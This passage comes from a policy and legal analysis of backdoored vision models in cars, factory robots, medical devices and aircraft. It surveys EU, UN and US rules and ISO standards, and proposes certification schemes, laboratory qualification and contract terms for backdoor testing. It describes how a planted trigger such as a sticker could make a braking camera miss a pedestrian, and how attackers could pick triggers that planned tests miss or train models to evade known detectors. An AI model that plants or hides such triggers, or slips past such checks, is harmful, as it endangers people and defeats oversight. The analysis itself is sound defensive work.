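The factory camera must also meet the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers safety components sold separately, including those that consist only of software.

The regulation's section on "Protection against corruption" requires manufacturers to identify safety-critical software and data and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also be able to show which safety software it is running and collect evidence of any change to that software. These rules mainly address tampering with a finished machine. If the model already contained the backdoor when the supplier installed it, the camera would correctly report that it was running the approved version.

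The rules on control systems go further. A control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that would create a hazard, and errors in its logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Both rules apply no matter when the error entered the system. Researchers have described poisoned models for years, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. It could point out that the regulation takes account of the state of the art, and that where nobody can fully achieve an objective, a manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. This defense would be stronger for failing to detect the trigger than for letting one camera control a dangerous robot.

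The manufacturer must document a risk assessment, but an outside body does not always check it. The regulation requires such a check for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly fits that description, but one whose weights stay fixed after training may not, even though it also learned its behaviour. Devices that detect people are on a second list of products, which manufacturers can assess themselves if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

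Under the omnibus, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that match the AI Act's, including those in Article 15, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the factory camera is subject only to the general rules on protection against corruption and on control systems.

The three laws cover different products:

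| Product | AI Act, Article 15 | Cyber Resilience Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | Indirectly, through new machinery requirements | Applies | Applies |
| Car | Indirectly, through future vehicle rules | Excluded | Excluded, except for machinery mounted on the car |
| Medical device | Applies directly if the AI is high-risk | Excluded | Applies where it is more specific than the device rules |
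| Certified aircraft | Indirectly, through future aviation rules | Excluded | Mostly excluded |

The Cyber Resilience Act may apply to a company that sells a general vision model, even when it does not apply to the car makers that buy the model, because the company did not design it specifically for cars. This gives car makers some indirect protection, but none if the publisher gives the model away outside any commercial activity.

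### Cars

The main rule for the braking camera is UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity. In the EU, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The official text on EUR-Lex defines a vulnerability as a weakness that one or more threats can exploit, so a hidden trigger fits the definition. An annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including hardware or software engineered to enable an attack. The annex does not list poisoned training data separately.

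*UN Regulation No. 155* (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, 2022) sets out two steps for vehicle approval. An authority first certifies the car maker's cybersecurity management system, which is its process for finding and handling risks. The authority then approves each type of vehicle. For this second step, the car maker supplies a risk assessment, a description of its protective measures and evidence that it tested them. The authority or a technical service checks these documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle.

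That procedure can miss the sticker even if everyone follows it. If the car maker's assessment treats the camera's model as ordinary software from a trusted supplier, it will probably list measures such as encrypted updates and signed files. The authority can confirm that these measures work, but they would still deliver the poisoned model intact to a million cars.

The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, which rules out the camera supplier, and that they must show how they manage risks from their suppliers, for example through contracts. A car maker that never asked where the model came from would struggle to show this. The pedestrian could use that failure as evidence of a breach, but he would still have to persuade the court that the rule was meant to prevent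 injuries like his.

A separate regulation, UN Regulation 152, requires a test of the emergency braking system. A car drives towards a dummy crossing a test track, and the system must brake hard enough to avoid the dummy or reduce the speed of impact. This is direct evidence of ordinary performance, but the test does not include a sticker as a trigger.

ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard published in 2021, describes how to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. Engineers list what an attacker might want to alter, work out possible attack routes, and rate each route by its likely harm and feasibility. The feasibility rating depends on the time, skill, knowledge, equipment and access the attack requires. Under the standard, car makers and suppliers should also agree who is responsible for each security task. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use it to support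 an application under Regulation 155.

Its method suits backdoors if someone applies it to the training data. Souly and colleagues found that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, which should raise the feasibility rating for those models. The engineers would have to make their own estimate for street images.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It addresses inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and calls for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the AI is safe enough. Its provisions on how companies collect and check data could expose a careless vendor. But a company could follow it carefully and still treat bad labels only as honest mistakes. The company also needs the security analysis from ISO/SAE 21434 to consider that someone may have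 chosen the labels to cause a crash.

American car makers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard requires them to get cybersecurity approval like that of Regulation 155. The federal regulator's cybersecurity recommendations are voluntary.

### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management, information security and testing. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually also needs approval from a notified body. These duties already apply and are broad enough to include a hidden trigger, such as a rule that makes tumour-detection software overlook tumours when a certain mark appears in the scan, but they do not mention poisoning.

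Article 15 of the AI Act will add that requirement for medical devices from August 2028, because the omnibus kept them among the products the Act applies to directly. The Commission had proposed moving them to the indirect route as well in December 2025, as part of a separate reform of the device rules.

Under the omnibus, notified bodies that already assess devices can also assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, six months before the requirements for devices begin, so a body that wants to do this work afterwards needs a designation under the AI Act. In its application, the body must use codes to list the kinds of AI it can assess, such as systems that process images and video. There is no separate code for expertise in poisoned models, so a manufacturer could choose a body with the right code and still get an assessor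 who has never used a backdoor detector.

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new applications since 29 March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The manufacturer must give the FDA:

1. a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale
2. evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, including a way to deliver updates
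3. a software bill of materials that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

FDA reviewers check these before the device goes on sale, which is a stronger control than self-assessment. But the list of materials would show only that the scan reader uses a certain published model, and would be the same whether or not that model was poisoned.

The agency's guidance is more specific than the statute. Its June 2025 cybersecurity guidance recommends that manufacturers analyse supply-chain threats and submit security test results. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning as a threat and recommends that manufacturers explain how they address such risks. Guidance does not bind companies, but a company that ignores it can expect questions and delay. Neither document requires weight analysis or trigger inversion, so a reviewer who wants such a test would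 have to request it case by case.

When premarket approval bars an American patient's claim, the FDA's question about poisoned data could be the only time anyone outside the company considered the danger.

### Aircraft

Aviation rules for large aeroplanes require that a failure that would cause a catastrophe be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours, and that no single failure cause one. Separate rules require protection against intentional unauthorised electronic interactions that could endanger the aircraft. Tampering with a model before installation might count as such an interaction, but a pattern painted on another aircraft to set off the model's hidden trigger would not seem to.

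These rules came before machine learning, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has spent several years adapting them. An early joint project with the Swiss company Daedalean studied a camera system that detects other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the resulting method, called learning assurance. Developers traditionally draw their process as a V, going down one side from requirements to the finished software and up the other through testing. The new method is a W, with an extra round of checks in the middle:

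1. Set the requirements for the system.
2. Collect and label data that match them.
3. Choose the network design, training method and measures of success.
4. Train the model and test it on data that it has not seen.
5. Convert it for the aircraft's hardware, then test it again.
6. Check independently that the data were suitable and that the developers used them correctly.

Steps 5 and 6 would make an attacker's work harder. Step 5 requires developers to examine the model that will fly, not just the version they trained, so they might notice a branch that conversion software added. The independent check in step 6 could reveal that a vendor delivered different images from those ordered. But the tests in steps 4 and 5 mainly measure accuracy, which a backdoor leaves intact.

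Cima and colleagues also discuss monitors that warn when the camera's input is unlike the model's training data. Such a monitor might react to a strange pattern on another aircraft, but it would be less likely to react to an ordinary airline logo, particularly if the attacker had put that logo in the training data.

The project produced research rather than a certification rule. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The omnibus also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. In time, this should bring the Act's wording on poisoned data and models into aviation law, with EASA and national aviation authorities checking compliance.

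The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on a joint process, ARP6983/ED-324, for certifying machine learning in aviation. It focuses on models that finish learning before installation. These models are easier to certify because the version inspectors examine is the one used in flight, but any backdoor in that version also remains after installation.

### Why functional-safety methods miss a planted trigger

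Many of these rules rely on functional safety, a set of methods for keeping a product safe when its electronics or software fail. The main functional safety standard for cars is ISO 26262. It distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn-out memory chip, from systematic failures, such as a programmer's mistake.

Engineers deal with random hardware failures by estimating how often each part will break. For the most safety-critical functions in a car, ISO 26262 suggests a target of less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. A hidden trigger doesn't change the estimated failure rate, because the chip, camera and wiring all still work when the trigger makes the model overlook a pedestrian.

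Engineers cannot estimate the rate of systematic failures in the same way, so they try to prevent these failures with clear requirements, reviews and tests. These measures work well against honest mistakes. A reviewer may notice a mistake because its author did not try to hide it, and tests tend to catch mistakes that affect common situations. But an attacker can look at the planned tests and choose a trigger those tests don't cover.

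An attacker can make a failure rate estimated from tests unreliable. If a system passes *n* independent tests, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. That holds only if the system meets the same mix of scenes on the road as in the tests, and an attacker can change the mix by parking a van that displays the trigger beside a busy crossing.

A related standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that are unsafe even though nothing has broken, such as a camera that cannot cope with low sun. Engineers applying it are expected to search for unknown dangerous situations, so it is a better fit for natural trojans. It leaves deliberate attacks to security standards. The car maker's safety and security teams therefore both need to work on what the car will do if the model gives the worst possible answer when it would do the most harm.

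### When the backup fails too

The usual answer to an unreliable part is to install two. If each of two cameras misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million. Failures are rarely that independent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables both channels, and a simple estimate of the risk is

*P*(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

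where *p* is the chance that one channel fails and *β* is the share of failures that affect both. If *β* is 10 per cent, the two cameras miss the same person about once in 10,000 times, which is a hundred times worse than the independent figure. If both run the same model and both can see the sticker, *β* for that failure is 1. The second camera then adds no protection against the trigger, although it still helps if the first one breaks.

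The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in this way on 4 June 1996. Two units measured its motion, and both ran the same software. When a number became too large for the space allotted to it, the backup unit shut down, and the main unit followed less than a tenth of a second later. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The inquiry board criticised a culture of planning only for random hardware failures, which a second identical unit can reasonably guard against.

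Using different software helps less than one might expect. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 people independently wrote a program to the same specification. On a million test inputs, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because different people found the same cases difficult.

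AI components from different suppliers can share a source of failure that the buyer doesn't know about. A car maker might buy cameras from two competing suppliers and believe it has two independent systems, when both suppliers fine-tuned the same published model. If that model contained a trigger that survived both rounds of training, both cameras contain it. Two models with different designs can also learn the same trigger from the same vendor's data. To judge whether its backup is independent, the car maker needs to know where each system's weights and training data came from.

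### What would still stop the car

An independent safeguard must detect the pedestrian without relying on the poisoned model and be able to apply the brake on its own. In the example, the most promising safeguard is a radar sensor with separate software. Radar measures reflected radio waves, so the printing on the sticker does not affect its readings.

The second condition is easy to overlook. People reflect radar more weakly than cars do, and a car that braked for every uncertain reflection would sometimes stop for a drain cover. Designers may therefore let the radar trigger braking only when the camera also detects an obstacle. That reduces false alarms, but it also means the radar can't stop the car when the poisoned camera misses a person. The same problem arises if another AI model combines the two signals and has learned to rely on the camera.

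| Safeguard | Would it act when the sticker appears? |
|---|---|
| A second camera with the same model | No |
| A second camera with a model trained from different data and weights | Probably, unless it has a similar weakness |
| Radar that needs the camera's agreement | No |
| Radar that can brake on its own | Yes, if it detects the man in time |
| A monitor that looks for broken hardware | No, because nothing has broken |
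| A monitor that looks for unusual images | Perhaps, but the sticker may look ordinary |
| The driver | Yes, if he is attentive and has enough time |

In the earlier case, the man steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and with a clean camera the car would have stopped in about 15 metres. If the radar needs 0.6 seconds to confirm that it has detected a person, the car stops in about 19 metres, just short of him. To limit the danger from false alarms, the designers might allow only half the braking force when the radar acts alone. The car would then hit him at about 34 km/h, which is much better than 50 km/h but could still injure him badly.

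If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels nearly 21 metres before he brakes, so it hits the pedestrian at full speed. At 30 km/h, the same driver could stop in about 16 metres. A lower speed limit near the crossing would have protected the pedestrian even though nobody knew about the trigger.

European rules let manufacturers choose their sensors. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one possible way to achieve robustness, and Regulation 152 tests how the car brakes, not which sensors it uses to detect the dummy. A car with one camera can therefore pass. Most factory machines must also have an emergency stop, but the Machinery Regulation allows it only as a backup to other protection. A worker has to press the button before the robot's arm reaches him, so he, like the driver, must react in time.

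## How a certification scheme could require backdoor testing

A radar sensor that can brake on its own protects the pedestrian even if nobody finds the trigger. A certification scheme could add to that protection by requiring someone to look for the trigger before the camera goes on sale. Several standards bodies have written AI security rules that such a scheme could build on. Most require companies to manage the risk of tampering but don't specify which backdoor test to run or what result is good enough.

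### What general AI security standards require

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is the broadest of them. ETSI is one of Europe's three official standards bodies, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract obliges them to. It separates what a company "shall" do from what it merely "should" do:

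| Subject | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Analyse threats and manage the risks | Include data poisoning in the analysis |
| Models from elsewhere | Re-run evaluations before using them | – |
| Public training data | Document where it came from and how the model uses it | Record the web address and the date |
| Components passed to others | Publish a digital fingerprint of each | – |
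| Testing | Test every release as part of a security assessment | Use independent security testers |
| Updates | Provide security patches where possible | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |

A camera supplier could meet every requirement in the middle column without running a backdoor detector. When the supplier re-runs evaluations on a downloaded model, it will probably repeat accuracy tests, which a backdoored model passes. ETSI accepts that companies tend to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It wants them to record their data sources so that, when someone reports a poisoned website, they can check whether they used it.

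ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) has a separate section on backdoors, but it describes methods without imposing duties. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the companion document on how to assess compliance with the 2025 standard was still in development in January 2026.

CEN and CENELEC, Europe's other two standards bodies, are writing the standard that matters most for the AI Act. Their *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from May, is meant to help companies comply with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It treats data poisoning and model poisoning separately, with measures to prevent, detect and respond to each. One clause covers testing resistance to poisoning and another covers acceptance criteria. Each clause is less than a page long, which leaves little room for detection rates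 for different kinds of product. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation.

The German standards body DIN closed its consultation on the draft, titled *Artificial intelligence* (2026), on 15 July. In June, CEN and CENELEC expected to publish the standard in January 2027. Providers that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the Act only once the Official Journal cites the standard. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote after a successful consultation, with comments held over for the next version. If they skip the vote on this standard, any request for a stricter poisoning test will have to wait for the second edition.

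In a non-binding guide to Article 15, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, names backdoors as a serious threat to people's rights. It warns companies not to treat the guide's list of threats as complete.

In the United States, NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in March 2025. It distinguishes backdoor poisoning from other kinds of poisoning and describes defences such as trigger reconstruction. The taxonomy gives certifiers common terms but doesn't set a standard for passing a test. In August 2025 NIST also proposed a set of control overlays for AI. An overlay selects measures from NIST's general security catalogue and adapts them to one use, such as fine-tuning a predictive model. The catalogue already includes controls on the provenance and authenticity of components.

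ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, including its suppliers and the origin of its data. Auditors can certify compliance, but the certificate covers the organisation, not its products. The first standard approved under the AI Act takes a similar approach. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as turning legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify.

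### Managing a risk and running a test

An audit of how a company manages risk can miss the backdoor that the sticker triggers, just as the approval of the car can. Suppose the camera supplier guards against poisoned models by downloading models only from the publisher's official page. An auditor can confirm that staff follow this rule, but the rule does not help if the publisher's original was poisoned.

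A certification scheme that requires backdoor testing would have to specify which file to test, the test method, the method's maximum error rates, and the result that blocks a sale. A supplier could then fail certification, which is almost impossible if the scheme only requires suppliers to have considered the problem.

Standards bodies have good reasons to prefer a law that requires backdoor testing without naming a detector. Detectors change every year, and a method that suits a language model may be useless for a camera. If a law named one detector, suppliers would keep using it after better ones appeared, and attackers would know which one to evade. The law should therefore require testing, and a certification scheme, which its managers can revise every year, should specify the test.

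### Who should do the testing

Reese and colleagues recommend that either a certification body or an AI red team (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test models before they go into critical systems. They do not choose between the two, but they point out that no single organisation can realistically vet all the public data and pre-trained models it depends on, which favours the certification body. If 40 camera suppliers build on the same published model, one laboratory can examine it for all of them. A company's own red team knows the product better, but it reports to the company that wants to sell that product.

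Childress and colleagues suggest that regulators require scans of a model's internal structure before granting type approval to a self-driving car or medical system. Under their proposal, accredited services would check networks for hidden branches before certifying them, much as laboratories evaluate smart cards and other security products under the international Common Criteria scheme.

Childress and colleagues call for "provable" scans, which is more than their own survey supports. Tools that prove mathematically how a network will behave become impractical beyond roughly 10 million parameters, and many vision models are larger than that. Asking experts to read the design is also unreliable. In one study they cite, only 37 per cent of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. Another of their proposals, for networks that software designs automatically, is easier to carry out. The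 developer declares in advance which building blocks the network may contain, and any unexplained block fails certification. A computer can check the network against that declaration, and the rule would also suit the braking camera.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate should give the fingerprint of the exact file that runs in the camera, after conversion for its chip, together with the camera's hardware version and its permitted use. A certificate that named only "the supplier's pedestrian detector" would be of little use after the first update. The certificate should also cover every other file that affects the output. In the malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face, the trigger was in a small formatting script, so a certificate limited to the weights would not have covered it.

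The laboratory's access determines what it can test:

| What the laboratory receives | What it can do |
|---|---|
| A sealed camera | Film scenes and check the output |
| The model's files | Weight analysis and trigger inversion |
| The files, the original published model and the training records | All of the above, and examine only what the supplier changed |

Annex VII of the AI Act gives a notified body access to the training data, but it allows access to the model's parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. That order makes sense for accuracy, which a laboratory can measure from outside, but not for backdoors, because a camera with a hidden trigger can pass any number of ordinary tests. A notified body could already argue that outside tests are always insufficient for detecting backdoors, but a certification scheme should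 grant access to the parameters from the start.

### Provenance records and signed models

The supplier would also hand over a provenance record, which should identify:

- the published model it started from
- each dataset, with its vendor and delivery date
- the training code and settings
- the conversion software and its version
- the person who approved each step.

Each entry includes the file's fingerprint and the supplier's digital signature, which shows who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. Childress and colleagues recommend chaining the entries by including the previous entry's fingerprint in each new one. To change an old entry secretly, a supplier would then have to rewrite every later one.

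A signature proves who issued a model but doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors. A publisher whose training data was poisoned will sign the model in good faith, and an insider who plants a backdoor may have the authority to sign the model himself. A record of a model's origin and training data is useful mainly for protecting against later substitution and for tracing tampering after it is discovered. If a data vendor finds that a contractor tampered with a batch of images in March, every supplier can look up whether it trained on that batch.

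The laboratory can check some entries by repeating the step. For example, it can convert the supplier's model again and see whether the fingerprint matches the file in the camera. A mismatch might reveal a branch that someone added afterwards. If the conversion software is compromised, repeating the step only reproduces the branch, so for high-risk products the laboratory should first rebuild that software from its source code with separate tools. Repeating the training is less useful because it is expensive and because tiny differences in the order of calculations usually produce different weights even without tampering.

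### How to qualify a laboratory

The scheme's managers have to test a laboratory's ability to detect backdoors before it tests any cameras. They could do this the way NIST tested the TrojAI detectors, using models the laboratory has not seen, some of which contain backdoors. Detectors often fail when the task changes, so the test models must resemble real products, and a laboratory that qualifies for cameras should have to qualify again for language models.

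Small tests are a poor guide. Suppose the scheme wants laboratories to catch more than 90 per cent of backdoors, and wants a detector that only just reaches 90 per cent to have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. Several designs achieve this, but they treat good laboratories very differently:

| Backdoored models in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 95 per cent passes |
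|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23 per cent |
| 46 | 1 | 32 per cent |
| 200 | 12 | 80 per cent |

With 29 backdoored models, more than three-quarters of good laboratories would fail by chance. The scheme therefore needs about 200 backdoored models for each main type of trigger, as well as clean models. A laboratory that raises no alarm on 59 clean models has shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent. TrojAI's testers built far more models than this, so a public body could feasibly build them and share them among laboratories, though each laboratory could not feasibly build its own.

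The managers also have to limit how often a laboratory can attempt the test. In the 200-model test, a detector that only just reaches 90 per cent passes about 3 per cent of the time. If a laboratory could try 20 independent variations, the chance that at least one would pass would be nearly 50 per cent. Two attempts a year, with new models each time, would be a sensible limit.

Current backdoor detectors may not reach a 90 per cent detection rate for cameras, given how poorly weight analysis did on TrojAI's object detectors. The scheme could then accept a lower rate, but it should print that rate on the certificate. For example, the certificate could read "No backdoor found, using methods that detected 60 per cent of sticker triggers in comparable models." A car maker could use this to decide whether it also needs radar.

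National accreditation bodies would check the laboratories' general competence, as they already do for other testing laboratories under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. They should also occasionally send each laboratory a component with a planted backdoor, disguised as ordinary work, so that the laboratory cannot reserve its best staff for the official examination.

When a supplier chooses and pays its own testing laboratory, the laboratory has a reason not to find backdoors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. The regulator assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Judging a neural network is harder than measuring smoke,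 but random assignment and central payment would work the same way.

### What follows an alarm

Most alarms will be false if backdoors are rare, so a single alarm should not be enough to reject a component. Ignoring every alarm that nobody can explain would be just as bad, since trigger inversion sometimes fails. A scheme could proceed in stages:

1. A second laboratory examines the same file with a different method.
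2. Engineers try to reconstruct a trigger and test it on a real camera.
3. If the camera fails near the reconstructed pattern, the component gets no certificate, whether the trigger was planted or a natural trojan.
4. If the alarm persists but nobody can reproduce a failure, the supplier must either retrain from a different base model or fit a safeguard that does not depend on the suspect one.

In the third case, the supplier will want to repair the model and submit it again. Since nobody can be sure that a repair has completely removed a backdoor, the scheme should treat a repaired model as a new component and keep the old alarm on its file. Retraining from clean sources is the better remedy. Similarly, the AI Act requires a provider whose system failed because of faulty training data to retrain the system before applying again.

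The laboratory may also discover that the trigger came from a published model that dozens of other companies use. Normal confidentiality terms would prevent it from telling them. The scheme's contract should therefore allow the laboratory to warn the publisher, the authorities and other certified users, but not to make the trigger public until those users have had time to replace the model.

### Updates and new detectors

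ETSI recommends new tests after a "major" update, but the size of an update is a bad measure of its risk. A change to a few weights can add a backdoor, while a large change to a camera's menus may be harmless. If a certificate is tied to the fingerprints of the certified files, it no longer applies when one of them changes.

| Event | What the scheme would require |
|---|---|
| New weights or network structure | Full backdoor tests |
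| Same model, new conversion software | Comparison of structures and tests on the converted file |
| Same model, new detector available | A scan of the archived file |
| Reports of unexplained failures | An immediate scan, and tests on any stored images |

Requiring full tests before a replacement model is released could delay urgent fixes. If a supplier discovers a trigger in a model used in a million cars, it should not have to leave them exposed for six weeks while a laboratory examines the replacement. The scheme could allow the new model to be used after a quick scan and withdraw permission if it later fails the full tests.

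ETSI (2026) specifies automated, continuous conformity assessment, arguing that occasional audits are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining. Continuous checks can confirm every hour that a car is running a certified file, but running a weak backdoor detector more often does not make it better at finding backdoors.

### Products that recognise their test

A product can pass an official test by detecting it and behaving differently, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. American regulators used to measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure, and ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of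 nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagen models far exceeded the American limit. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested again and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

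Europe now requires emission tests on the road as well as in the laboratory. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check at least one car already on the market for every 40,000 new registrations.

A backdoored camera differs from these diesels in an important way. Volkswagen's software misbehaved whenever there was no test, so almost any honest measurement on the road would reveal it. The sticker rule misbehaves only near the sticker, which testers are as unlikely to meet on the road as in the laboratory. In-use testing therefore solves some problems and not others:

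| Deception | Announced laboratory test | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| The camera recognises the test track and behaves well only there | Passes | Tests on ordinary roads |
| The supplier submits a clean model but ships another | Passes | Cameras bought anonymously, whose fingerprints the laboratory compares with the certificate |
| An attacker has trained the model to evade a known detector | Passes | Detectors that the laboratory keeps secret and changes |
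| The camera fails only near a rare sticker | Passes | Weight analysis or trigger inversion, and an independent safeguard |

If a certification scheme keeps its detectors and test models secret, a supplier that fails cannot easily challenge the result, and outside researchers cannot find flaws in the detectors. The scheme could publish its retired detectors and test models each year, and let an appeal panel examine the current ones in confidence.

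### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

A certificate could do harm if a car maker relied on it and omitted radar. Buyers tend to read "certified" as "safe", but no backdoor test can show that a component is safe. Printing the test's detection rate on the certificate helps professional buyers but will mean little to a driver. The scheme should therefore forbid suppliers from using the certificate in consumer advertising, and should never accept a clean scan as a substitute for an independent way to stop the car.

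Certification would cost small suppliers more per product. A €60,000 certificate adds 6 cents to each of a million cameras, but €30 to each of 2,000. The AI Act already requires notified bodies to reduce their fees for small providers in proportion to their size. Certifying popular base models once would save small suppliers more, because each would pay only for an examination of its own changes. But this would push suppliers towards the same few models, and a backdoor that a laboratory missed in one of them would end up in thousands of products. The scheme can limit this danger by publishing how many certified products depend on each base model, so that a car maker does not choose two cameras built on the same one.

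Suppliers will object that the weights are their most valuable secret. This objection is weaker for a camera built on a free model, since most of the file's contents are already public. For other models, the laboratory can do the examination at the supplier's premises, on a machine without internet access. Laboratories that evaluate smart cards have long read manufacturers' source code under similar conditions. The laboratory also needs to keep its detector secret, because a supplier that obtained a copy could train its next model to evade detection.

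Backdoor tests will go out of date quickly. Childress and colleagues complain that public collections of backdoored models hardly change after release, so a defence can look strong while failing against newer attacks. They propose holding annual rounds with new kinds of trigger and converting each model with several versions of the conversion software to check that the detector still works. A certification scheme could adopt both ideas and let the backdoor part of a certificate expire after a year. Certificates under the AI Act can last up to five years for AI in regulated products, which is far too long for this kind of evidence.

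### When a victim can sue the certifier

A certifier that only tests the camera is not among the companies liable under Article 8 of the product liability directive. The pedestrian would have to show that the certifier was negligent and that it owed a duty to him, not just to the supplier that paid it.

Europe's leading case concerns Elisabeth Schmitt, who received breast implants in Germany in December 2008. In 2010 French authorities discovered that their manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), had been using industrial silicone. PIP became insolvent, so Schmitt sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had assessed PIP's quality system, for €40,000. TÜV had visited the factory eight times in about ten years, always by appointment. Schmitt argued that if TÜV had checked the delivery notes, it would have found that PIP was not buying the approved silicone.

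In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), the Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But when a notified body has evidence that a device may not comply with the rules, it must take all steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court added that the system exists to protect patients, but national law determines whether a patient can claim compensation from a careless notified body.

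National courts have since reached different conclusions. The BGH dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because TÜV had no such evidence. In a health insurer's case in 2020, it held that the rules on notified bodies can give injured patients a claim, and sent the case back to a lower court. A Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent towards women with PIP implants. Lawmakers also changed the inspection rules, and the current Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples.

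A laboratory that tests cameras could take on further duties if one of its own detectors raises an alarm, a fingerprint does not match, or it receives a warning that the base model is poisoned. If it received three alarms, ran a fourth scan that found nothing and issued the certificate, it would be in a much weaker position than TÜV was in Schmitt's case. A scheme that requires backdoor tests also creates a duty that TÜV did not have, because skipping a mandatory test is careless even without a warning sign.

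English courts have treated certifiers' liability for property damage differently from their liability for personal injury. In 1995 the House of Lords rejected a claim by cargo owners against a ship classification society. The society's surveyor had let a cracked ship sail with temporary repairs, and the owners lost several million dollars when it sank. The judges feared, among other things, that such claims would burden a body that worked for the safety of everyone at sea. Three years later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the Court of Appeal allowed an injured passenger to sue an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as airworthy. The pedestrian's case is closer to the passenger's because his broken leg is also a physical injury.

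American courts may hold a company liable if it carelessly performs a service that protects third parties and someone's reliance on that service leads to harm. If the car maker skipped its own tests because the camera had a certificate, the pedestrian could base a claim against the certifier on that reliance, even if he had never heard of the certificate. In 1969 a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval, but the court refused to apply strict liability.

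A claimant suing a testing laboratory would have to prove that a careful test would have found the trigger, so the laboratory's archived files and raw scores would be important evidence for both sides. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes their liability. Too much liability could make laboratories reject every component that raises an alarm, including clean models that suppliers then could not sell. A scheme can reduce that pressure by protecting laboratories that followed its procedure and disclosed their detection rates, while leaving them liable if they ignored an alarm or skipped a test.

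## How buyers can require backdoor testing in contracts

A car maker does not have to wait for a certification scheme, because it can refuse to buy a camera that nobody has tested for backdoors. Safety law sets minimum requirements for every supplier, but a purchase contract can require more because a supplier can turn down the order. A contract can also be more specific. The AI Act requires measures against poisoning "where appropriate", while a car maker can specify the testing laboratory, the file to be tested and the required detection rate, and withhold payment until the camera passes.

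### Who can insist on a test

This works for a company that orders a million cameras. A workshop that orders 50, or that pays for access to a popular language model, must accept the supplier's standard terms or not buy. Larger companies can have the same problem. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, told the US government that contractors usually have no leverage over the developers of the language models in their products. The association wants lighter duties for its members, but its description is credible because those members include both model developers and companies that build on the models.

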